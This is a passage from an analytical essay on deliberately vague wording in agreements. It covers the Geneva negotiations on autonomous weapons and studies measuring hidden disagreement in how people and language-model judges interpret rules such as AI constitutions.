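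Israel welcomed the new order because it thought the old one encouraged readers to infer a requirement for ongoing human control over the weapon. In its view, human judgement could also work through the system's design and mission planning. Britain agreed with the change and argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the original wording but were willing to compromise, Canada on condition that the paragraph still made people responsible for deciding how much control was necessary. According to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean news magazine report, Portugal and Pakistan were among those who defended the old order, fearing that the new one could allow machine control without any human involvement.

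Ireland suggested a way to keep weapons under human control, which included preserving the ability to act on a human judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a person would have no time to intervene. Almost everyone could endorse some version of the principle of human control, but specifying when people must be able to intervene exposed a disagreement about a weapon that armies already use.

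The negotiators had similar trouble writing down the minimum itself. The draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). All the governments say they accept that law, but 한겨레21 reports that Israel wanted to remove the requirement to anticipate the effects because it thought the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the available information. The United States thought the clause duplicated another one. Austria found the objections hard to understand, because the clause had long been in the draft without complaint and, in Austria's view, only repeated existing law. The clause is not in the final report.

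Negotiators also removed the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel had said that some of these terms were unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions. A weapon would be traceable, for example, if people could record, preserve and reconstruct its inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that nobody could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Negotiators cut the terms anyway, along with a limit on how many attacks a weapon could make by itself.

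The report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September, includes the phrase "control and human judgement" and describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had referred to functional integration. The chair said the new words meant the same and avoided a term that delegations might understand differently. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the two descriptions are equivalent. Integrated parts usually depend on each other, but a sensor somewhere in a network can operate together with a missile that could fire without it. Under the new description, that sensor might count as part of the weapon and need a legal review, so the new term may also be open to several readings.

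### What the phrase achieved and what it delayed

On 21 November 2026 the parties to the convention gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that they postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Military powers including the United States and Russia had blocked the start of treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

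"Instrument" now provides some of the ambiguity that "meaningful" used to provide. Austria can treat the next two years as preparation for a treaty, and Türkiye can take part even though it has said the group's work should not be a step towards one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

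The phrase has nevertheless done some good. It gave campaigners and military powers a common subject even though they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, and their discussion of it produced a list of practical measures. Some interpretations of it have also converged. During the September session, the Red Cross agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. This position, held by supporters of strict rules, demands much less than human approval of everything a weapon does.

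In return, they have waited more than a decade for a binding limit and still do not have one. Panama reminded the group that it had set out to prevent these weapons from operating without human control, and that armies are now using them. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told a preparatory meeting that the September report was well below its expectations because a few delegations had demanded changes in the last days. But it also called the common understanding "no minor feat". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

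A clearer phrase probably would not have brought a treaty sooner. Russia has said it sees no convincing argument for any additional restriction, and under the consensus rule it could have blocked a precise text at least as easily as a vague one. Holland Michel himself lists the dysfunction of multilateral talks as one cause of the deadlock. The hope of bringing everybody along more likely did harm by keeping the willing states in a forum where every state has a veto. Those states could have written a stricter treaty among themselves, as the opponents of landmines did. The countries with the most advanced weapons would probably have stayed out of it, so civilians might not have been safer.

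### Ways to settle part of a question

A minimum is most useful to people who don't trust whoever will interpret the rest. Suppose the tenants keep the word "undue" but add that no reading of it may allow a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000. If F is the set of readings that meet this minimum, the rule now permits only the readings in R ∩ F. Of the three limits in the earlier table, 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 remain. Each of the 100 people accepts at least one of these, so all 100 can still support the rule if they are hopeful about the final choice. The 45 people in the middle group accept both, so they can now sign even if they expect a stranger to choose.

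The tenants have to set the minimum carefully, because a minimum of 1 in a million would rule out every limit the 25 most lenient people accept. The minimum can also become the whole rule. A manufacturer whose only definite obligation is to stay within 1 in 100,000 will probably build a robot that barely does so, and the 30 strictest people would then live with a limit they had rejected.

People may not even agree that a list is a minimum. In Geneva, the Red Cross insisted that every listed measure was required, though the details could vary, and warned that the measures would become meaningless if states treated them as optional. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh had noticed that the wording caused this problem, because expressions such as "inter alia" and "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options.

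The parties can name someone to interpret what they leave open. On the last day of the September session, the chair recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the weapon chooses for itself. These clarifications were useful and didn't require anyone to reopen the text.

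But the chair's term was ending, and nobody had given him authority to bind later negotiators. Türkiye then put on record its understanding that "control and human judgement" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia would go further and let each state decide on the forms of control, so every party would be its own interpreter. An interpreter with real authority creates the opposite problem. At Rambouillet, the Serbian side expected the head of the mission to use that authority against them.

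Parties can also set a date for settling what they have left open, but they may miss it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the goal for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warned that governments might not even begin to negotiate one by then. They did not, and states that preferred no treaty lost nothing by missing the date.

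A deadline puts pressure on people only if they dislike what happens when it passes. The tenants could decide that the robot must stop on 1 September unless they have chosen a limit by then. The tenant with the bad hip would then be eager to settle, but the parent could get the robot out of the lobby by refusing every proposal. If the robot kept running under the engineer's settings, the manager would have little reason to settle. The fairest default is probably one that both the parent and the manager dislike, such as a robot that runs only at night and at the manager's expense. They may find that almost as hard to agree on as the limit.

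Postponed questions can also disappear. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation said during the talks that it could accept one paragraph because later negotiators would work out the details, including exceptions for countermeasures. The December draft has such an exception in its clause against making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. By 한겨레21's account, the final report omits that clause, so later negotiators have no agreed text to work from.

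People can avoid the definition by listing the cases they agree on, which is close to Sunstein's advice to move towards particulars. The tenants already agree that the robot may drive through an empty basement at night and may not charge at people in a corridor. Governments could likewise list a ship's defences against incoming missiles as acceptable and a weapon that hunts individual people in a city as unacceptable. People need to agree only on each case, so nobody has to explain what makes control meaningful.

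The list doesn't settle cases that fall between its entries. Israel's Harpy NG drone can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. Like the ship's defences, it attacks equipment. But because it searches for so long, its target may have moved next to a school since the drone was launched, and nobody has to approve the strike. A government that wants to permit the Harpy will compare it with the ship's defences, and one that wants to forbid it will compare it with the weapon in the city. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's model predicts this sort of quarrel, in which each side argues from the precedent that suits it. The list also needs regular additions as engineers build new weapons, and under a consensus rule any government can block an addition.

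The last technique is to have a mediator collect the readings in private, so that nobody has to reveal a disagreement in public. Critch and Krueger gave an early statement of the idea in 2020, when they proposed AI systems that help people find mutually acceptable plans.

Privacy makes it easier to be honest, but each side can still gain by lying. Suppose the parent would accept a robot that moves at up to 5 kilometres an hour, the manager wants at least 3, and the mediator chooses the midpoint of the overlap. If both tell the truth, the robot moves at 4. The parent could get 3.5 by claiming that 4 is her maximum, and the manager could get 4.75 by claiming that 4.5 is his minimum. If both lie, the mediator finds no overlap and reports that they cannot agree, although any speed from 3 to 5 would have suited them both.

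The result the mediator announces also reveals something about people's private answers. If only two people take part and the mediator finds no overlap, each learns that the other rejects everything they would accept. In a larger group, people can learn almost as much by submitting slightly different answers and asking for the result again.

People may also change their answers when an agreement is about to become final. The Geneva chair held many informal consultations between sessions, and Austria believed that no delegation had a problem with the clause about anticipating a weapon's effects, but objections came in the final week. The group had warned of this at the start of the December draft, noting that no part of the text had reached consensus until all of it had.

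## Whether people who share a rule read it the same way

Defenders of constructive ambiguity usually have in mind people like the Geneva delegates, who knew they read a phrase differently. Critics worry more about people like the tenants, who read one differently without knowing it. To judge between these two views, we need to know how often people who share a sentence read it differently, and whether they notice.

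### Finches, whales and politicians

Psychologists have measured this most directly for single words. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person in the animal group was given one target, such as a finch, and saw every pair of the nine other animals on the list. For each of the 36 pairs, such as a whale and a penguin, they chose the animal more similar to the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. Each pair appeared twice, to separate settled opinions from random clicks.

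Marti and colleagues report that people repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, while two different people gave the same answer only about 50 per cent of the time. If everybody had the same idea of a finch and answers varied only because people slip or hesitate, two people would match each other about as often as one person matches herself, so slips and hesitation can't explain most of the difference.

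The 50 per cent figure is hard to interpret, though. If a share p of people choose the penguin, two people picked at random give the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. But the reported figures for individual words run from 33 to 62 per cent, so they are probably not simple match rates. If they are corrected for chance agreement, for example, 50 per cent would mean that two people give the same answer about three times in four.

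Other results from the experiment don't depend on this number. The researchers sorted people into groups who answered alike, using a statistical model that adds a group only when the better fit justifies the extra complexity. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each politician concept. The average chance that two random people had the same version ranged from 14 to 70 per cent across the animals and from 13 to 33 per cent across the politicians.

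The researchers also estimated how many versions their sample had missed, using a formula that ecologists use to count species. Suppose a sample contains ten versions, of which four are held by one person each and two by two people each. The basic formula adds about 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 unseen versions, because finding many versions held by only one person suggests that the sample missed others. Using a refined form of the formula, the researchers estimated a total of around 50 versions for some words.

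People were bad at guessing how many others agreed with them. They guessed about two-thirds whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80 per cent. Even when almost nobody else gave their answer, most people thought they were in the majority. Their guesses did rise for answers that nearly everyone gave, so they had not ignored the question.

If people are equally bad at guessing how others read safety rules, members of each of the three groups in the apartment building would expect about 67 of the 100 people to share their view of an acceptable limit. The groups actually have 30, 45 and 25 members. Nobody would see a reason to raise the matter at the meeting, because everyone would assume that most people agreed with them.

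The experiment was very different from negotiating a safety rule, however, because nobody was bargaining and nothing depended on the answers. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree about every bird they see. They have different concepts in Marti and colleagues' sense, but no hidden disagreement.

Some of the differences may also reflect disagreement about the world rather than about what a word means. In another experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about whether an adjective fitted an animal or a politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They also disagreed about whether Donald Trump is interesting, and two people can disagree about that even when both know whom the name refers to. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may have meant different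 things by "interesting".

These objections limit what the experiment shows about rules, but they don't make people more likely to agree on what "undue" means. The experiment found more versions of people's concepts of politicians than of animals, and people can disagree about what counts as "undue" at least as much as they can about a politician.

### From different meanings to different verdicts

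Differences like these matter for a rule only if they affect how people use the words. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, found a pattern in how people differ. When comparing animals, some people go mainly by biological kind, while others give more weight to where the animals live and how they behave. People who grouped animals by kind also tended to group objects by kind, putting a train with a motorcycle instead of a platform, although the correlation was modest (0.33).

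In a game that followed, one player gave three one-word clues to a word and another player tried to guess it. Pairs with similar habits of comparison guessed right more often. But the effect was small and only just statistically significant, and unlike people at a meeting, the players couldn't ask each other questions.

Duan and Lupyan describe an older survey experiment on a question that works more like a rule. A US Census Bureau tobacco survey asks, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?", and the answer determines whether the interviewer asks more detailed questions. Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad (2000) asked people what they had taken the question to mean. About half had counted only puffs they inhaled, and the other half all puffs. Twenty-three per cent counted only cigarettes they had finished, while 54 per cent counted a cigarette after a single puff. Respondents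 also disagreed about whether hand-rolled or clove cigarettes counted. Across the 37 concepts in the study, only 51 per cent of respondents endorsed the majority interpretation.

Somebody who has taken one puff from each of 130 cigarettes and finished another 20 has smoked 150 cigarettes if a single puff counts, and 20 if only finished cigarettes count. This is a hidden disagreement in the full sense, although the sentence it concerns looks precise and contains a number. The same could happen to the tenants after they agreed on a yearly injury risk of 1 in 100,000, if the parent counted bruises as injuries and the manager counted only what needs a doctor.

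Engineers who write software requirements have long worried about ambiguous wording. In 2006 Francis Chantree and colleagues distinguished "nocuous" ambiguities, which are likely to lead to misunderstandings, from innocuous ones. Many sentences have two grammatical readings but cause no harm because everybody picks the same one. Harm comes when people pick different readings and each finds their own so natural that nobody asks which was meant. Chantree and colleagues studied phrases joined by "and" or "or". A typical case would be "The robot must stop for adults and children who are running". One programmer would make the robot stop for an adult who is standing still, another would not, and both might think the sentence was clear.

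### Traders who bet on the wording

People read rules more carefully when they have money at stake, but they still end up in disputes. In prediction markets, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen, and each contract has a written rule for deciding the outcome. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* examined 10,000 of these rules from two markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. A language model graded each rule for ten kinds of flaw, such as failing to name the source that will settle the question. A statistical model used the grades to predict which contracts traders had disputed. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the statistical model picked the disputed one about three times in four. Contracts with the worst overall grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best.

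Vague wording is therefore associated with real disputes, though it may not cause all of them. An event that is hard to judge may also be hard to describe in advance. The language model may have memorized some famous disputes during training, which would make its grades look more accurate than they are. A trader who is about to lose also has a reason to look for a second reading he hadn't thought of when he placed the bet. In that case, the traders had no hidden disagreement at the start, and the wording only let the loser dispute the result later.

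Disputes are also rare on these markets, which gives some support to people who would leave terms unsettled, because most events turn out the same under every plausible reading, like the robot's trips through the empty basement. But we can't tell from the number of disputes how many traders held different readings that no event tested.

### Putting a number on disagreement

AI companies now write principles about as broad as the tenants' rule, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In a common training method, a language model judges which replies follow the principles, and developers use its judgments to train another model. Software can apply the same principle to thousands of cases, so researchers can look for those where interpreters disagree.

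Researchers who took their methods from American law measure a rule's ambiguity by the entropy of the verdicts. They give several interpreters the same rule and the same case. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y, the disagreement on that case is

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

D is 0 when everyone reaches the same verdict and, with two possible verdicts, 1 when the interpreters split evenly. The parent, the manager and the tenant with the bad hip all let the robot drive through the basement at night, so D is 0 for that case. Two of the three think it broke the rule by driving through the lobby at half past three, so D is about 0.92. The researchers average D over many cases to score the whole rule. If the robot made nine trips like the basement one and one like the lobby one, the tenants' rule would score about 0.09. The average depends heavily on which cases are included, and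 a rule can score low even when people disagree about a case they care about a great deal.

In one study, five openly available language models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules the proportion was above 85 per cent, including one that requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

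Much of this disagreement may have little to do with values. Anthropic originally wrote its principles as comparisons between two replies, such as which one most supports freedom and equality. The researchers turned each into an absolute requirement, such as that a reply "must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". It's usually possible to say which of two replies is better, but it's hard to say whether a good soup recipe meets that requirement. Some of the models' disagreements were probably about what to do with a rule that didn't apply.

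One remedy, familiar to lawyers, is to tell every interpreter to use the same method. The researchers tested twelve methods on the five rules that had divided the models most, including a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that looks to its purpose. The models disagreed most, or nearly so, when given no method. A shared method usually reduced disagreement, but only a few of the twelve did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

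The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. Here the interpreters were a single language model, prompted with each of the twelve methods in turn. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that reduced disagreement without straying far from the original. On 5,000 conversations that they had kept aside for testing, entropy fell sharply for all five rules they tried:

| Original requirement on a reply | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
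|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and assembly | Not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
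| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared these versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions all replace a duty to do something with a duty to refrain. A response that gives a soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so on a strict reading it breaks the original rule, though it satisfies the new one. This is a sensible repair for a chatbot that mostly answers everyday questions, but someone who wanted the chatbot to speak up against cruelty has lost something and might not accept the weaker rule. The researchers say that more consistent judgments do not guarantee that a rule matches what its writers intended.

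The last two revisions may also not reduce disagreement between people. "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" is hardly more precise than "minimize long-term risks", yet the entropy fell by about 95 per cent. The prompted interpreters now gave the same verdict, but two people who disagree about which risks matter could disagree about the new sentence just as easily.

### Looking for the cases that divide

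Ordinary conversations are usually an easy test of a rule. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for difficult cases. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by 50 per cent, with no caveats. The model can't follow that instruction and also give good business advice.

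The researchers gave more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from four companies. They scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. In more than 220,000 cases at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000 the divergence was substantial across most of the models. These counts don't show how often models disagree in daily use, because the requests were designed to divide them. Models from different companies also follow different rules, so they can disagree even when each company's rules are unambiguous.

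Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models that were all subject to the same 2025 version of the Model Spec. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply complied. All five replies failed in 0.7 per cent of cases where the five models mostly agreed, and in 9.7 per cent of cases in the range where they disagreed most. If five quite different replies all break the rules, there may be no reply that follows them. For example, some requests for risky information bring the instruction to assume the user's best intentions into conflict with the safety restrictions, so a model could break the restrictions by answering or the instruction by refusing.

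The judges disagreed with each other too. Across 5,000 replies, each pair of judges agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent. They would have agreed on a little over 50 per cent by chance, given how often each one found fault. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the three together scored 0.42. Their disagreement also affects the main result. The share of the most divisive cases in which all five replies failed rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection is enough to fail a reply.

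Some of the judges' disagreements closely resemble the tenants'. In one case, a homeschooling parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. OpenAI's o3 passed the reply because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Both judges were applying a requirement to be factual, and neither had overlooked anything. OpenAI would have to decide whether an omission can breach that requirement to settle the matter.

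Disagreement between models can also point to a gap in the rules rather than an ambiguity. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, and the judges passed every reply. Some replies also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. The Model Spec permitted both kinds of reply and gave no reason to prefer the more helpful one.

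### Agreeing on every principle and still disagreeing

The parent and the manager might agree on what each principle means and still reach different decisions, because they combine the principles differently. Suppose the building has three principles: keep children safe, deliver promptly and don't block the hallway. At half past three, two of them are reasons to let the robot cross the lobby and one is a reason to make it wait. Someone who follows the majority of the principles will let it cross, while someone who puts children's safety first will make it wait.

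Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested whether different ways of applying the same principles lead to the same decision. They began with records of which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Language models then produced lists of principles that might explain those choices, so no group had negotiated the principles. For each new pair of replies, a model recorded which reply each principle favoured. The researchers could turn these votes into a decision in several ways. Taking a simple majority of the principles and having a language model read the whole list led to the same choice only 73 per cent of the time. With clearer principles, the figure rose to 78 per cent.

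Both methods predicted what people had preferred about equally well, at 65 and 66 per cent with the clearer principles. A developer who looked only at those scores would see no reason to worry about which method to use, even though the two gave different answers in more than a fifth of cases.

Clifford and colleagues also checked whether different models interpret a single principle the same way. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 72 per cent of the time. One model, asked again, gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time. So roughly 19 of the 28 disagreements in every 100 comparisons between models might have occurred even if the same model had answered twice. Marti and colleagues' participants were more consistent, giving the same answer 88 per cent of the time. When two AI judges conflict, it makes sense for an engineer to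 ask each of them again first, since either may change its answer.

### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

All this work on written rules for AI uses language models as interpreters, mainly because they are cheap and can judge thousands of cases in a day. Their disagreements may not resemble those of people. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 138 disputes about insurance contracts. In one, a driver has cover for damage to "car accessories", and a minor accident breaks his car's satellite navigation system. An earlier study had asked 1,338 Americans whether the insurance covered losses like this.

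Purushothama and colleagues gave fifteen language models the same cases, with nine versions of the question. Some versions changed only the order of the options, from "yes or no" to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model disagreed with a statement. These changes could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's, and for some models this was true only on certain versions of the question. Newer models may be more consistent, but their consistent answers could still differ from what most policyholders would say.

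A panel of models can mislead people writing a rule in either direction. The models may split over a question people would never raise, such as whether a soup recipe shows a desire to benefit humanity. They may also agree on a case that would divide people, because they learned from much the same text and the outcome doesn't affect them. A model told to read "undue" narrowly doesn't have a child who walks through the lobby and could be harmed. This lack of a personal stake is a more serious problem for safety principles than for insurance contracts, because much of the disagreement about acceptable risk comes from who has to bear it.

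None of these studies asked people who had endorsed a safety principle to apply it to particular cases. They make it likely that hidden disagreement about such principles is common and that people underestimate it, but nobody can yet say how common. Critics of vague wording therefore can't assume that every broad consensus is empty, nor can its defenders assume that people who share a principle know what they have left open.

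The tenants could check in 15 minutes whether they read their rule the same way. Before the vote, each of them would read ten short scenes, write down whether the robot breaks the rule in each, and guess how many neighbours will give the same answer. A language model could help write the scenes, starting with those on which its own answers vary. Suppose 55 tenants said the robot would break the rule by crossing the lobby at half past three, 45 said it would not, and both groups expected two-thirds of the building to agree with them. The tenants would then know that they needed to discuss that case.

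## Whether vague wording wins wider support

Defenders of a word like "undue" assume that it attracts people who would reject more precise wording. In the example of the 100 people in the apartment building, it does so only if everyone is hopeful that their preferred reading will win, and real people may be less hopeful.

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Sally Dong, Luke Thorburn, Andrew Konya and Michiel Bakker tested whether vague proposals attract support from opposing camps by postponing the argument over how to apply them. They expected this effect but found no sign of it, and they found some evidence that people are less enthusiastic about vague proposals.

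### Scoring a rule by its verdicts

Their measure, DELTA, uses a set of cases and a set of raters. For each case, each rater answers whether the rule permits it and, separately, whether the rule prohibits it. The verdict is 1 if the rater thinks the rule permits it, 0 if the rater thinks the rule prohibits it, and one half if the rater answers no to both questions. A verdict of one half can occur when a rule bans students from using AI for homework and the case is a student who uses AI to quiz herself.

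If x is the average verdict on a case, the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x). Two verdicts drawn at random conflict with probability 2x(1 − x), which is never more than one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. The rule's DELTA score is the average disagreement over all the cases. Like the entropy measure that other researchers applied to Anthropic's principles, it is 0 when everyone gives the same definite verdict and 1 when they split evenly.

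Suppose ten tenants judge whether the rule lets the robot cross the lobby at half past three. Five say the rule permits it, three say the rule prohibits it, and two say the rule does neither. The average verdict is (5 + 2 × ½)/10 = 0.6, so the disagreement is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. All ten agree that the robot may cross the basement at night, so the disagreement in that case is 0. The rule's DELTA score on these two cases is 0.48.

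Individual uncertainty accounts for 0.2 of the 0.96. This is the average we get by applying the same formula to each tenant's own verdict, which gives 0 for the eight who were definite and 1 for the two who were not. The other 0.76 measures how far the tenants differ from each other, and equals four times the variance of the ten verdicts.

If all ten had said "neither", the rule would have received the maximum score of 1, even though they would all have read it the same way. One of the rules that Dong and colleagues scored is "The university affirms its commitment to truth", which has no clear bearing on most disputes about campus speech. Constructive ambiguity, by contrast, requires people to find definite and opposite meanings in the same words. The researchers use the total score to compare ambiguity with support, so their results cover both empty sentences and sentences that each side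 can read its own way.

Most of the raters were simulated. GPT-5 invented 30 people with a stake in each topic, in pairs with opposing interests, and a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated each person's answers. GPT-5 also wrote most of the cases by searching for situations that one version of a policy allows and another forbids.

The researchers checked these simulated scores against people in one domain. They wrote 20 university policies on speech and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, divided equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged the cases under each policy. The researchers told them to apply the text as a referee would, whatever they thought of the speech. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is only a moderate match, but the simulated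 scores did much better than a language model's direct ratings of how ambiguous each policy was.

Direct ratings of this kind can go wrong because wording that sounds precise may still divide people. One example in the paper is a requirement that new commercial buildings reach net-zero carbon emissions "from the date of completion". A developer who pays for tree planting abroad may think the building complies, but an environmental campaigner may disagree. To expose this weakness in direct ratings, Dong and colleagues constructed 20 policies about Australia's head of state, ten that sounded vague but produced agreement and ten that sounded concrete but produced disagreement. DELTA ranked the ten that produced agreement as the least ambiguous. Language models that judged the wording directly put the policies in nearly the reverse order. Dong and colleagues don't claim that DELTA would do well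 on a set designed against it.

### Support across opposed groups

The first test of support used Pol.is, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Dong and colleagues took one conversation from Taiwan, about regulating Uber, and three from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate policy. In each, the platform had sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers measured a statement's support across both groups by the lower of their two approval rates. A statement with approval rates of 60 and 55 per cent therefore scores 55, higher than one with rates of 90 and 30 per cent, which scores 30.

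None of the four conversations showed a stable positive link between ambiguity and this score, whatever minimum number of votes the researchers required to count a statement. In the Austrian conversation about energy, vaguer statements scored somewhat lower, with rank correlations from −0.14 to −0.30 at the vote minimums where the link was statistically significant. The researchers call this result suggestive because it appeared in only one conversation.

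The second test used data from the Habermas Machine, a language-model mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Dong and colleagues reanalysed the part of the experiment in which a representative sample of people in Britain met in groups of four or five to discuss questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Each person wrote an opinion, and the machine drafted four statements that the group might share. Members ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the machine then wrote four revised versions. Members also rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

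Dong and colleagues scored the 612 winning drafts and revisions for ambiguity, then looked at the 203 discussions that had started with at least one person on each side. As ambiguity increased, fewer people strongly agreed with the statement, and more agreed slightly or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little, though it should have fallen if vague wording won over opponents.

These data are observational, so the vagueness may not have caused the lukewarm ratings. Strong disagreement within a group may have caused both, by leaving the machine nothing more specific for members to agree on and by making them less likely to rate the result highly. The comparison also includes only statements that won their group's ranking, so it leaves out the precise drafts that split a group and lost. Because the analysis pools everyone's ratings, it cannot show whether a statement won over some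 opponents while losing a similar number of supporters.

The Pol.is result has a different weakness, which is that nobody checked the simulated scores against people's in either dataset, and noisy scores make real effects harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between ambiguity and support across the divide were 0.3. If the simulated scores follow human ones as loosely as they did for campus speech, and their errors are unrelated to support, the expected correlation would be only 0.3 × 0.48, or about 0.14. A conversation with 100 statements can easily produce a correlation that size by chance. The data are therefore evidence against a large benefit from vagueness, but they don't rule out a small one. Dong and colleagues also note that they didn't control for statement length, extreme rhetoric or machine translation errors.

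### Hiding who gains most

Vague wording did help in a laboratory game. Agranov and Schotter (2012), in *Ignorance is bliss*, recruited 279 students at New York University. In each round, two players separately chose to go to the Empire State Building or to the less famous AXA building. In three of the game's four versions, they earned money only if they chose the same place. A number, x, determined how much each would earn:

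| Announcement about x | Earnings at the Empire State Building | Pairs who met there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 8 | 33% |
| 2 | 9 and 9 | 81% |
| 3 | 13 and 10 | 41% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 9 and 9 on average | 69% |

At the AXA building, the two players' earnings were reversed. When players knew that one of them would earn more at each place, they often failed to meet and earned nothing. When they heard only that x was 1, 2 or 3, neither could tell who would earn more, and most went to the famous building. In the last five rounds, 78 per cent of pairs met there, nearly as many as when players knew their earnings were equal. The announcement "x is low" worked almost as well once players had learned what "low" covered.

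In other sessions a student made the announcements and earned whatever the two players earned together. Of the 34 announcers whose strategies the researchers could classify, half concealed the unequal payoffs. Nine of these told the truth at first and switched to concealment after their players repeatedly failed to coordinate. Groups with a concealing announcer earned an average of 449 tokens, compared with 375 for the others.

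The benefit depended on hiding the whole inequality. Agranov and Schotter changed one of the possible values of x from 2 to 1.5, so that a player who heard "low" could expect 8.33 tokens at one building and 8.83 at the other. Only 49 per cent of pairs then met at the Empire State Building in the last five rounds, compared with 74 per cent in the original version. A difference of half a token was enough to bring back most of the difficulty in coordinating. This suggests that a vague clause may not reassure a party that already expects to lose by it, as the Serbian delegation did at Rambouillet.

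Both players in this game would accept either building, since they prefer any meeting to none. The announcement only stops them quarrelling over which one to choose. The equivalent in the apartment building would be asking the tenants to choose between two equally safe doors for the robot before anyone has worked out whose flat will get the noise. The 30 strictest tenants and the 25 most lenient have a harder problem, because no injury limit is acceptable to both groups. The game is no evidence that vague wording can help them.

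### Candidates who do not say how much

In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) surveyed 1,001 American adults to test how voters react when one candidate is precise and the other is vague. The precise candidate took an exact position on a seven-step scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. The vague candidate might, for example, promise to increase services without saying how much. Only half the respondents saw the candidates' parties.

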